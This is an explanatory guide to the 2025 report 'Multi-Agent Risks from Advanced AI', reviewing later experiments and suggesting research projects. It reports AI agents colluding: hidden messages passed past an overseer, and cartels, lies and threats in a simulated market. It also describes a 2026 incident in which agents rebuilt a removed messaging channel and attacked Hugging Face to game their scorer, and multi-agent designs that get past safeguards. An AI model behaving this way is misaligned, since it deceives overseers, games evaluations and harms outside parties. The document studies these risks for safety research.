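# "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" (Hammond et al. 2025): the report as a research agenda for newcomers

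## What is the report, and what are its three ways for groups of AI agents to fail?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues, is a 96-page technical report on what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. An agent is an AI system that pursues goals and acts with some autonomy, usually on behalf of a person, group or organisation, called its principal. Agents that interact, and may adapt to one another, form a multi-agent system. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of these systems into three modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion). They also identify seven risk factors that can cause these failures, and propose research on each.

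The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems and people, released the report on 19 February 2025. Work on it began in 2023, when researchers at the foundation held discussions with members of the British government body that later became the AI Security Institute. That year, the foundation and Apart Research, an AI safety group, also ran a hackathon that produced some of the report's thirteen case studies. The long preparation partly explains why some experiments use models as old as GPT-3.5. In its announcement, *New Report*, the foundation wrote that most of the dynamics the report describes had not yet emerged.

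Hammond, the foundation's research director, led the work with 43 co-authors from universities such as Oxford, Toronto and Carnegie Mellon and companies including Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The authors note that, because there are so many of them, being listed does not mean that a person or their employer endorses every claim. Jakob Foerster led the part on miscoordination; Jesse Clifton, Edward Hughes and Joel Leibo led the part on conflict; and Hammond led the part on collusion.

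Hammond and colleagues exclude any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. They therefore leave out alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue what its principal intends. They look beyond alignment because agents that serve their principals faithfully can still end up in conflict if the principals' interests diverge.

Hammond and colleagues distinguish their report from three earlier works on similar subjects. David Manheim (2019) traced multi-agent failures to over-optimisation, in which a system pursues a target so hard that its behaviour departs from what the designer meant. Not every risk factor fits that explanation. Jesse Clifton's agenda (2020) focused more on research directions for cooperation and conflict than on the risks themselves. Allan Dafoe and colleagues (2020) concentrated on the capabilities that cooperation requires and left out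 cases in which cooperation is the problem.

### Two questions and two games

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures by whether the agents share the same objectives and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination is when agents that share an objective fail to cooperate, although people want them to. Conflict is the same failure among agents whose objectives partly agree and partly clash (a mixed-motive setting). Collusion is cooperation that people did not want. The classification leaves out the case where people would like agents with completely opposed objectives to cooperate, because there one agent can gain only what another loses.

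Two small games, which are not from the report, illustrate the differences. In each cell, the first number is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

*Illustration 1: choosing a side of the road*

| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| **A drives on the left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A drives on the right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The agents here have a common interest in the strict sense that Hammond and colleagues require, because they rank all the outcomes identically. (Two agents that each want the same prize for themselves would not qualify.) But the table gives neither agent a reason to pick one side over the other. If each picks at random with even odds, they fail half the time. An agent that has learned "left" always succeeds with others that learned "left" and always fails with those that learned "right". One message can solve the problem. A announces "left"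 and B follows, since neither has any reason to lie or disobey.

*Illustration 2: a prisoner's dilemma*

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. So A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Two agents that reason this way get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. An announcement no longer helps, since an agent that has promised to cooperate still gains by breaking the promise.

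Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome in a mixed-motive setting that lies off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which no agent can gain without another losing. Mutual defection is off the frontier because both agents would gain if they cooperated and got 3 each. The definition is broad enough to cover wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes, but unlike ordinary usage, it excludes the plain exploitation of one agent by another. When A defects and B cooperates, nothing can raise B's payoff of 0 without cutting A's payoff of 5, so that outcome is on the frontier.

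The same table can also describe two sellers setting prices, where "cooperate" means keeping the price high and "defect" means undercutting. Mutual cooperation is then collusion, and the sellers earn 3 each at the expense of buyers, who are not in the table. Whether 3, 3 is a success or a failure thus depends on how it affects people outside the game. This is a practical problem because a method that helps agents sustain cooperation over a fishing ground might also help them sustain high prices.

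The report also defines collusion more broadly than the law does. It may be hard to attribute an intent to collude to simple pricing algorithms, and existing law may not cover what they do. Agents with identical objectives can also collude, for instance when one AI system is assigned to check another's work and the two cooperate to get around the check.

### Miscoordination: drivers trained apart

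Hammond and colleagues ran their own experiment on miscoordination. They gave two copies of GPT-3.5 extra training on question-and-answer pairs about driving. One copy learned the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and the other learned an Indian rule of moving left. An image-reading model then described simulated scenes to both, each with an ambulance approaching from behind on a two-lane road, and each copy chose an action such as "move to right lane". The pair blocked the ambulance in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the extra training.

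This result was largely to be expected, because the experimenters trained the two models on incompatible conventions and then put them in a situation that required a shared one. A control pair trained on the same convention would have separated the effect of clashing conventions from any general harm done by the extra training. Hammond and colleagues call the experiment simple and offer it as an illustration. It shows that conventions can clash, as the road table already does, but not how often agents will encounter clashing conventions in practice.

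More recent work suggests that agents can miscoordinate even when they weren't trained separately. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of one model, Qwen3.5, a shared set of eight targets and ten steps to take them all, with no communication. With a standard prompt, the agents finished 97% of episodes when they had to pick the same target at each step, but 41% when they had to pick different targets. Two copies that see the same scene tend to pick the same target and collide, then correct themselves in the same way and collide again.

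Choosing at random is a poor solution. If two agents choose independently from the same probability distribution over eight targets, they collide with probability at least 1/8, a minimum they reach by spreading their choices evenly. Two targets disappear after each success, so the chance of clearing the board in the minimum four steps is at most 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.27. Similarity between agents therefore helps when they must match, as in the driving experiment, but hurts when they must divide the work. Yuan and colleagues largely solved the problem with a prompt that made each agent work out a division of labour from the scene and its own label ("Leader" or "Follower"), which raised the success rate above 99%.

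These agents could not talk, but agents that can talk may also fail to coordinate. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of coding agents that could message each other at any time. Each agent had to add one feature to the same piece of software, and the two features were compatible but touched overlapping code. Pairs built on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that did both jobs. Messaging reduced conflicts between their edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague or late, and agents broke commitments or misjudged what their partners were doing. One word is enough in the road game because both sides know exactly what they have to agree on, whereas working that out is much of the job when agents share software.

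### Conflict: the shared lake

The report's example of a social dilemma is GovSim, a simulation from *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin et al. 2024) that tests whether language models can manage a shared resource. Five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time, then see one another's catches and discuss them. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, so the group can safely take half the stock each month, or 10 tons each from a full lake. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses. A run counts as a survival if the lake lasts twelve months. Two other scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same mathematics.

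Hammond and colleagues write that "even the most advanced LLMs achieved only a 54% survival rate". The original figure is 53.3% (8 of 15 runs), and it belongs to a single model, GPT-4o, which had the highest result in 2024. Claude 3 Opus survived in 46.7% of runs and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while eight of the thirteen models in the main results never survived.

It is less clear that these collapses show a conflict of interest. Many models destroyed the resource in the first month, before the agents could discuss it or retaliate. In a partial replication, *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) added a sentence telling the agents how much the group could take before stocks would shrink. With that sentence, GPT-4o-mini survived all twelve months instead of collapsing in the first. Most of the models that had failed at the fishing task also succeeded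 at a mathematically equivalent one, removing rubbish from a shared house. An agent that overfished for its own gain would have little reason to stop on learning the safe limit, so poor foresight probably explains much of the early failure. A conflict of interest fits one of the original experiments better. When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer with instructions to maximise its own profit, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%.

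Newer results depend heavily on the rules of the game. Curvo and colleagues found that GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 kept the lake from running out of fish in every run, though they tested only the fishing scenario and ran it three times for each of the original models. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah 2026) used a similar game with four agents, and GPT-5, GPT-4o and o3 survived every run when all four had equal power. That game makes restraint easier than GovSim does, because agents also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool. An agent that takes one unit gains 1 point but loses three quarters of a point in shares, so its immediate net gain is only a quarter of a point.

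Borah then made one agent a "king" who moved last, saw what the others had taken and could take everything that remained. GPT-5's survival rate dropped from 100% to zero and o3's fell to 40%, but GPT-4o still survived every time. Removing discussion is also damaging. In Yuan and colleagues' version of GovSim, which had no discussion phase, Qwen3.5 agents with a standard prompt sustained the resource for only about a quarter of the rounds on average. The old survival figure is a poor guide to present models, but a good score among equals who can talk does not predict a good score under other arrangements.

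### Collusion: German petrol stations

The evidence for collusion comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software that adjusts to competitors, past prices and other data became widely available in 2017. No public record showed which stations had adopted it, so economists inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Because local conditions that affect profits might also influence a station's decision to adopt, they used adoption decisions at the brand's headquarters as a statistical stand-in for the station's own.

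In the 2020 working paper, Assad and three co-authors estimated that adoption raised margins by 9% at stations with local competitors but not at stations without any. In markets with exactly two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. Hammond and colleagues quote both percentages but don't mention that the 28% applies only when both stations adopted.

That condition is the most telling part of the study because if the software raised margins merely by predicting demand better, a lone adopter or a local monopolist should have profited too. Margins rose only when competing stations all used such software, which suggests that something in their interaction caused the increase. The published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), reports the same pattern and extends it to markets with three stations, where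 margins again rise only if all adopt. Its abstract gives no percentages, so the 9% and 28% are best cited as working-paper estimates.

Hammond and colleagues conclude that the results "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. Two of the economists, Clark and Ershov (2023), were more careful, writing in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that adoption "may have softened competition". Their caution seems right, since higher margins do not show what the software had learned to do. Even so, this is the strongest of the three pieces of evidence, because it concerns real prices and customers. It is also the furthest from advanced AI, because the pricing software of 2017 was far simpler than the agents the report is about.

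### Which failures will more capable agents avoid?

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others, though it could still pose risks in the near term. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, because the agents' objectives are in tension with the outcome people want, and more capable agents may produce worse results.

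The report cites some evidence of collusion in older models. It describes a 2024 study by Sumeet Motwani and colleagues in which one language model tried to pass a hidden message to another while an overseer monitored them. GPT-2 never succeeded, GPT-3.5 succeeded 18% of the time, and GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time.

The forecast for conflict is harder to assess, because capability includes both foresight and skill at exploiting others. Foresight helps in a repeated game, where an agent that looks ahead can see that overfishing now will leave the lake empty next month, and larger models did better in the original GovSim experiments. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, become free-riders in public goods games, where each player decides how much to pay into a common fund. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026)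 surveys such experiments and concludes that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut 2026) most directly challenges the hopeful part of the forecast. In its experiments, ten copies of a model played a game in which each held information that others needed. Sending that information carried no penalty, and every agent was told to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple script that requested what each agent needed and answered every request completed about 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, the weaker o3-mini 50%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 79%. Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance in the game was only 0.16, although eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship.

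To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. o3 reached 95% of the optimum when software answered every request, so it could play the game. It reached 15% when software made the requests and o3 only had to answer them. They interpret this as withholding. The evidence for withholding is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary play but scored 17% when the requests were automated. A flood of requests may explain part of that low score.

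If this reading is right for o3, it affects the classification as well as the forecast. The ten agents were told to pursue a shared objective, which would make their failure miscoordination, the kind that greater capability should cure, but their behaviour suggests that they may not have shared that objective. The remedy that worked also depended on the problem. Explicit instructions to request, send and submit roughly doubled the performance of models that had trouble playing the game, whereas models that withheld information improved when the experimenters paid the sender a small bonus for each truthful answer.

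## What makes these failures more likely?

Hammond and colleagues use the term "risk factor" for a mechanism that can produce miscoordination, conflict or collusion largely regardless of the agents' exact incentives. They list seven, and say that the list is not exhaustive and that the factors can overlap. The factors often combine. For example, a dispute may start because one side knows something the other doesn't, escalate because each side reacts to the other, and last because neither can make a promise the other would believe.

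### Information asymmetries

An agent with its own interests may gain by withholding what it knows, which can prevent deals that would benefit everyone involved. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved a general version of this in 1983. Hammond and colleagues describe the result in words, but a standard example shows how much value is lost when these deals fail.

A seller can supply an item at cost c, and a buyer values it at v. Each number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and each side knows only its own. A trade creates a gain of v − c, so the two should trade whenever v is greater than c. If both sides knew both numbers, they would trade half the time, and the expected gain would be 1/6, counting no trade as zero.

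Now suppose the buyer and seller name their prices at the same time, and trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least the ask. The buyer bids less than its value to get a better price, at some risk of losing the deal, and the seller asks for more than its cost for the same reason. In the best equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, a buyer with value v bids 2v/3 + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks 2c/3 + 1/4. They therefore trade only when v − c is at least 1/4. If the buyer's value is 0.6 and the seller's cost is 0.4, the buyer bids about 0.48 and the seller asks about 0.52, so they don't trade, even though trading would have produced a total gain of 0.2.

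A positive gain of size d has probability density 1 − d, so the expected gain is the integral of d(1 − d) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, about 16% less than 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other trading rules do better on average here if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises the trade.

Smarter agents would not recover this loss, because the calculation already assumes that both sides reason perfectly. The loss comes from the incentive to misstate one's value or cost, and an agent that was honest about these would get worse terms. But the theorem covers a single deal in which neither side can check the other's claims. It does not predict how much real agents would lose, and agents that could prove what they know might avoid much of the problem.

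### Network effects

When agents pass information along a chain, small errors at each step can add up to a large one. Hammond and colleagues tested this with 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each article, and GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as one for teenagers. After each rewrite, a new instance of GPT-3.5 answered the questions and GPT-4 marked the answers. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

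If every rewrite keeps the same fraction r of the correct answers, then 0.96 × r⁸ = 0.60, so r is about 0.94 and each rewrite loses roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers. A single rewrite would lower the score from 96% to about 90%, and someone who tested only one rewrite might well approve the system. At the same rate, twenty rewrites would lower the score to about 30%. A better model would probably lose less per rewrite, but even a 1% loss each time would remove about 40% of the correct answers over fifty rewrites.

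The claim in the case study's title, that transmission through AI networks "can spread falsities and bias", goes beyond what the experiment measured. For example, a rewrite for teenagers that leaves out a date loses a mark even if it adds nothing false. The rewriting model also never went back to the original article, which a careful editor would do.

In networks of similar agents, errors can also coincide. Three independent reviewers that each miss 5% of mistakes would all miss a given mistake about once in 8,000 times, but three copies of one model that all miss the same mistakes would still miss 5%. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, so the second case is the more realistic worry.

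### Selection pressures

Training rewards some behaviours over others, and developers and users then choose which systems to keep. Both processes can favour traits that nobody intended, especially if they reward agents for beating one another. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each agent gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only an agent's lead over its opponent counts, these two outcomes are equally good because the lead is zero in both, while defecting against a cooperator gives a lead of 5. Selecting agents for relative performance therefore removes the reward for cooperating.

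The report's evidence is a 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, who is also an author of the report. They had populations of language model agents play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, in which later agents could inherit successful strategies. According to Hammond and colleagues, Claude populations kept cooperating at a rate of 80–90%, GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini populations were the most volatile and often fell below 60%.

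These percentages need some caution because the chart beside them plots a different quantity, the agents' average final resources, over five runs per model. Vallinder and Hughes also ranked the models differently in their own abstract, where Gemini 1.5 Flash scored higher than GPT-4o, though Claude did best in both accounts. The experiment selected among strategies and left the models themselves unchanged, so although it shows that models respond differently to selection, it doesn't show that selection gives a model worse dispositions.

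Newer evidence concerns training itself. Anderson's August 2026 article for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses run by AI agents. Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left out both for Claude Opus 4.8. This evidence is closer to the report's concern, though it doesn't separate the effects of the two kinds of training.

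### Destabilising dynamics

Agents that react to one another can form a feedback loop, in which each response provokes a larger one. Hammond and colleagues mention two pricing bots on Amazon that raised the price of a biology textbook to $24 million in 2011. Simple rules can have a similar effect. Suppose one seller always charges 1% less than its rival, and the rival always charges 25% more than the first seller. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller's price were fixed, but together they multiply the prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, each round. A $50 book passes $1 million after 47 rounds.

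The report's main example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Trading volume was almost eight times what it had been at the same time the day before, and much of the activity came from high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell far faster than people can. The report's main text describes algorithms entering "an unexpected feedback loop", but its boxed case study cites later research that found the algorithms did not cause the crash, although they contributed to it by exploiting temporary market imbalances.

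Software that only amplifies a crash can still be dangerous, and its speed leaves people little time to step in. But one crash involving much simpler software is weak evidence of how language model agents would behave in a market. Hammond and colleagues also discuss chaos, in which tiny differences in starting conditions lead to very different outcomes. Researchers have found chaos in mathematical models of learning agents, where it can become the norm as the number of agents grows. Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among the leading AI systems of early 2025.

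### Commitment and trust

Two agents may miss a good outcome because neither can trust the other to do its part. A credible commitment can solve this problem by binding an agent to a course of action in a way that others believe. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A binds itself to cooperate if B cooperates and to defect otherwise. B then gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and both get 3.

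But the same power that makes A's promise believable also makes its threats believable. A could bind itself to a harsher rule and cooperate only if B cooperates and also hands over 1.5 of its payoff. B does better to accept, since it keeps 1.5 instead of getting 1. A then gets 4.5. If B has already bound itself to refuse all such demands, both get 1. Hammond and colleagues warn that this could lead to a race to commit first.

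Hammond and colleagues illustrate the danger with Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War to guarantee a nuclear launch if an attack incapacitated its leaders. It was supposed to deter an enemy from striking the leadership first in the hope of escaping retaliation. The report describes Perimeter as automatic and largely irrevocable, but according to David Hoffman's 2009 history, which it cites, a small crew in a bunker kept the final decision.

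Keeping people involved does not guarantee safety either. In 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Both cases are weak evidence about agents that choose their own commitments, because these machines carried out commitments that people had designed. They do illustrate a troubling incentive to remove human control, since a threat is often most credible when no person can stop it.

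### Emergent agency

Emergent agency occurs when a group develops goals or capabilities that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound, although a single termite may be unable to. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of this factor "necessarily quite speculative", and it is the only factor for which they offer no case study. They knew of no example that involved advanced AI agents or posed an obvious risk.

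An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 came much closer. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reported in its newsletter that OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another since May and helping each other with cybersecurity tests. OpenAI removed the message system in early July, after the agents caused a service outage, but agents built another within days.

Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) that OpenAI had intended its agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible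 to complete as instructed, and they were looking for another way to get a passing score. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, whereas the Center for AI Safety described the attack as an attempt to steal answers.

The evidence for an emergent capability is fairly strong. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even in a very long run. Work also continued after individual agents stopped. One agent with a dwindling budget passed its notes to another, which then directed much of the research. Control was looser than Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) suggests when it describes "a sprawling hierarchy". Of 30 agents the investigators sampled at random, 9 had at some point received work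 that traced back to this coordinator.

It is harder to show that the group had a goal of its own. Many of the agents already wanted the same kind of thing, a passing score, before they met, although Gizmodo wrote that they stopped pursuing separate goals and formed a "hive mind". Wijk and colleagues used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest period, and each agent could have several. It labeled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They relied heavily on AI throughout, and the model that did the analysis, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also one of the two models involved in the incident.

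The best evidence for a group goal is that some agents risked their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. Several believed they had little chance of passing anyway, so they had less to lose. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but agreed after others urged it. This apparent loyalty to the group can be a trait of each individual agent. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes training agents to work under the direction of others played an important role in making them defer to other agents.

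Hammond and colleagues would ascribe a goal to a group only when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. In this incident, the agents' similar aims and readiness to help one another already explain most of what happened. The incident shows large-scale cooperation that OpenAI did not want, which Hammond and colleagues would class as collusion. It probably also shows an emergent capability, but it does not clearly show a goal that no individual agent had.

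### Multi-agent security

A group of agents can be insecure even if each member passes its own safety tests. An agent that would refuse a harmful request may carry out one part of it if that part looks harmless on its own.

In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) measured how much a group's design matters. They gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to groups built on the same model, changing only how the groups divided roles, communicated and shared memory. They also gave each design ordinary tasks to see how useful it was. The table shows some results for GPT-4o. In the group designs, a coordinating agent plans the work and others carry it out.

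| Design | Harmful browser tasks completed | Ordinary browser tasks completed | Harmful coding tasks completed | Ordinary coding tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 93% | 9% | 58% |
| Coordinator directing one step at a time | 3% | 93% | 25% | 70% |
| Coordinator with two specialists | 38% | 95% | 26% | 42% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31% | 98% | 18% | 48% |

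In the browser, the group with two specialists completed almost four times as many harmful tasks as the single agent and was slightly better at ordinary ones, so a company that tested only usefulness would have had some reason to choose the more dangerous design. Much of the difference arose at the planning stage, where the single agent refused 75% of harmful tasks and the group refused 40%.

Across all their experiments, Hagag and colleagues found that most multi-agent designs were more vulnerable than a single agent and that none was safest in every setting. However, splitting up the work does not always make a system less safe. Directing the work one step at a time gave the lowest rate of harm in browser tasks, but one of the highest in coding tasks.

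GPT-4o was an old model by 2026, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems. A third set of tests, on controlling a desktop computer, is even less informative. The rate of harm rose from 4.5% with a single agent to 9.1% with four specialists, but this was a change from two to four tasks out of 44, and GPT-4o could do almost none of the ordinary desktop tasks in any design. The browser result is harder to dismiss because the gap was large and the underlying model was the same.

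Developers still publish few tests of this kind. In August 2026, Anderson, who also co-wrote the architecture study, looked at the safety documents that accompany new models. The only multi-agent evaluations in them were Vending Bench Arena and some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5.

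## Which research questions could a newcomer take up?

Hammond and colleagues propose forty research directions, three to six for each failure mode and risk factor. They group most of their recommendations under evaluation, mitigation and collaboration across fields.

Evaluation means finding out how likely and severe the failures are. It includes testing agents together, simulating large populations of them, and checking how well such tests predict what happens in the real world. Mitigation means preventing the failures, for example by letting agents reward one another for cooperating or by securing the channels they interact through. Collaboration means using what other fields know, such as how financial regulators deal with automated trading. The groups overlap. For example, a biologist who simulates how cooperation evolves among AI agents is doing both evaluation and collaboration.

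Researchers have since taken up several of these directions. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al. 2026) compares four ways of getting self-interested language models to cooperate. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained one language model to influence what another learns. A project described in the Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) will test whether norms and institutions from human societies help agents cooperate. The table gives one question for each background.

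| Background | Question from Hammond and colleagues | Skills and resources | Work in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Do agents rewarded for beating others become more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for their own results? | Reinforcement learning; one data-centre GPU is enough for a small model | Anthropic traced Claude's lies and cartels in a simulated market to its training, but did not separate the effects of two kinds of training |
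| Economics and game theory | How can agents give one another reasons to cooperate? | Game theory, some programming, a budget for model calls | Tewolde and colleagues tested four mechanisms on six models and published their code |
| Complex systems and evolutionary biology | Which models stay cooperative when the most successful agents spread? | Evolutionary game theory, simulation | In simulations by Tewolde and colleagues, such selection reduced cooperation in plain social dilemmas but raised it to 90–100% under three of the mechanisms |
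| Security | Can several agents together get past safeguards that stop one agent? | Experience of attacking systems to find weaknesses; an isolated test environment | Hagag and colleagues found most multi-agent designs more vulnerable than a single agent |
| Law and policy | Who is liable when several agents cause a harm that no developer or user intended? | Liability law; no computing | The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a well-documented case, but one company ran all the agents, so it leaves out the problem of dividing blame between owners |
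| Ethics | Which agreement should agents choose when several are possible and the parties prefer different ones? | Moral philosophy or the theory of collective choice | The Centre for Human Progress project will judge the norms that agents settle on by explicit standards of fairness |

A newcomer could also study the ethics question experimentally. The Centre for Human Progress cites a 2026 study by Tennant and colleagues in which four leading models changed their moral judgments in up to 22% of cases when they received the same considerations in a different order. An agent with that weakness might accept a worse deal because the other side spoke first.

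### Paying one another to cooperate

The economics question leads to peer incentivisation, a mitigation simple enough to work through in full. Agents change one another's incentives directly, usually by transferring some of their own payoff. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector gets 5 and its victim 0, each agent could bind itself to transfer an amount t to the other if the other cooperates.

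| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | t, 5 − t |
| **A defects** | 5 − t, t | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − t by defecting, so A should cooperate when t is more than 2. If B defects, A gets t by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A should cooperate when t is more than 1. So when t is more than 2, A does better by cooperating whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Smaller payments don't fully solve the problem. When t is between 1 and 2, each agent does better by cooperating only if the other defects.

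When both agents cooperate, the two payments cancel out, so the promises cost nothing if they work. But getting the agents to make them is difficult. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie that side payments will not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each player chooses its own promises independently.

For example, suppose B has promised to pay A 2.5 for cooperating. Instead of making the matching promise, A promises B 1.1 if B cooperates while A defects, and 2 if A itself cooperates. The promise of 2 makes cooperating worse for A than defecting, so A will certainly defect. B then gets 1.1 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. A ends up with 3.9, more than the 3 it would have got from mutual cooperation.

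One solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone accepts it. Tewolde and colleagues tested this in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma. They told each model to maximise its own points. Every agent proposed a contract, the agents voted, and each then decided whether to accept the winning contract before playing. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 when everyone cooperates, the average payoff was 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.80 with contracts.

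The other mechanisms did less well. Letting agents hand their decision to a mediator gave 0.70, and repeated play with the same partner gave 0.59. Reputation, where agents change partners but can see how a new partner behaved before, gave 0.32 at best. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history, and a newcomer could usefully investigate why.

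### Have these methods reached language models?

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues wrote that there had "yet to be any real transfer" of such methods to language-model agents, or to real-world settings where agents could monitor and reward one another. The claim about language models is now out of date. Besides the contract experiments, Garcia Segura and colleagues have gotten opponent shaping, a related method, to work with Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Instead of using payments, an agent learns to act in ways that change what the other agent learns.

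They had two copies of the model play simple games repeatedly. One copy updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The other, the shaper, updated only after its partner had updated five times, so its training rewarded it for steering the partner's learning. Two ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma ended up defecting against each other and got 1 point per round. A shaper could instead lead its partner into an exploitable pattern. In games that favour cooperation more strongly, the same method improved both players' results.

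These results may not transfer to real-world settings. In both studies, the agents chose from a few labelled actions, and the software knew exactly who had cooperated. Real work is rarely so clear. If two coding agents promise to pay each other for help, someone has to decide whether a vague message or a late edit counts. A newcomer could add that uncertainty to the published contract experiments by having the software sometimes misreport what an agent did, and then measure how much error the contracts can tolerate.

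Peer incentivisation can also do harm. If A and B are the two sellers from earlier and t is 2.5, a seller that undercuts its rival gets 2.5 instead of 5, so both keep their prices high at the buyers' expense. The calculation is the same as before because it leaves out the buyers' losses. Since the payments cancel when both sellers comply, an investigator looking only for money transfers would find nothing. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion. Anyone who tests such a method should include a third party who can lose from the agreement, and report that party's payoff alongside the agents' own.

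### A starter project: rewriting the news again

Hammond and colleagues published the code for their experiment in which GPT-3.5 rewrote news articles eight times. One person could rerun it with current models, after checking that nobody already has.

Do articles lose more facts when models rewrite them eight times in a row than when a model rewrites them once, and does the loss depend on whether the same model does every rewrite?

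**Articles.** The original articles came from a collection covering 2018 to 2023, so current models may have seen them in training and could answer questions or restore lost facts from memory. It would be better to use 100 articles published after the models' training data ends, and to drop any question that a model can answer without the article.

Model X does all eight rewrites in one chain, model Y does all eight in a second, and the two models alternate in a third. The single-model chains are needed for comparison, since a mixed chain might do badly only because one of its models is worse. If the mixed chain's score falls between the other two, mixing has probably made little difference. Three runs per article, each with a different order of writing styles, make 900 chains and 7,200 rewrites.

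As a baseline, X and Y each rewrite every original article once in the chain's final style, which takes another 600 rewrites. Without this baseline, the experiment could not separate the damage done by the chain from the damage done by the final style alone. A humorous style, for example, might drop half the facts in a single rewrite.

The main measure is the share of questions answered correctly from the final text. The answering model should also be able to reply "not stated", so that the researcher can count missing facts separately from false ones. The original experiment did not separate the two. A person should check a few hundred of the automated marks.

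The researcher should decide in advance what result would count against the worry. One reasonable choice is a gap of less than 5 percentage points between the chain and the baseline, with no increase in false answers. The ten questions about one article are not independent, so the researcher should average their results and treat the article as the unit of analysis. If the gap has a standard deviation of about 15 points across articles, the researcher can estimate the average gap from 100 articles to within about 3 points either way. An observed gap of 1 point would then be fairly convincing, but a gap of 4 points would be inconclusive.

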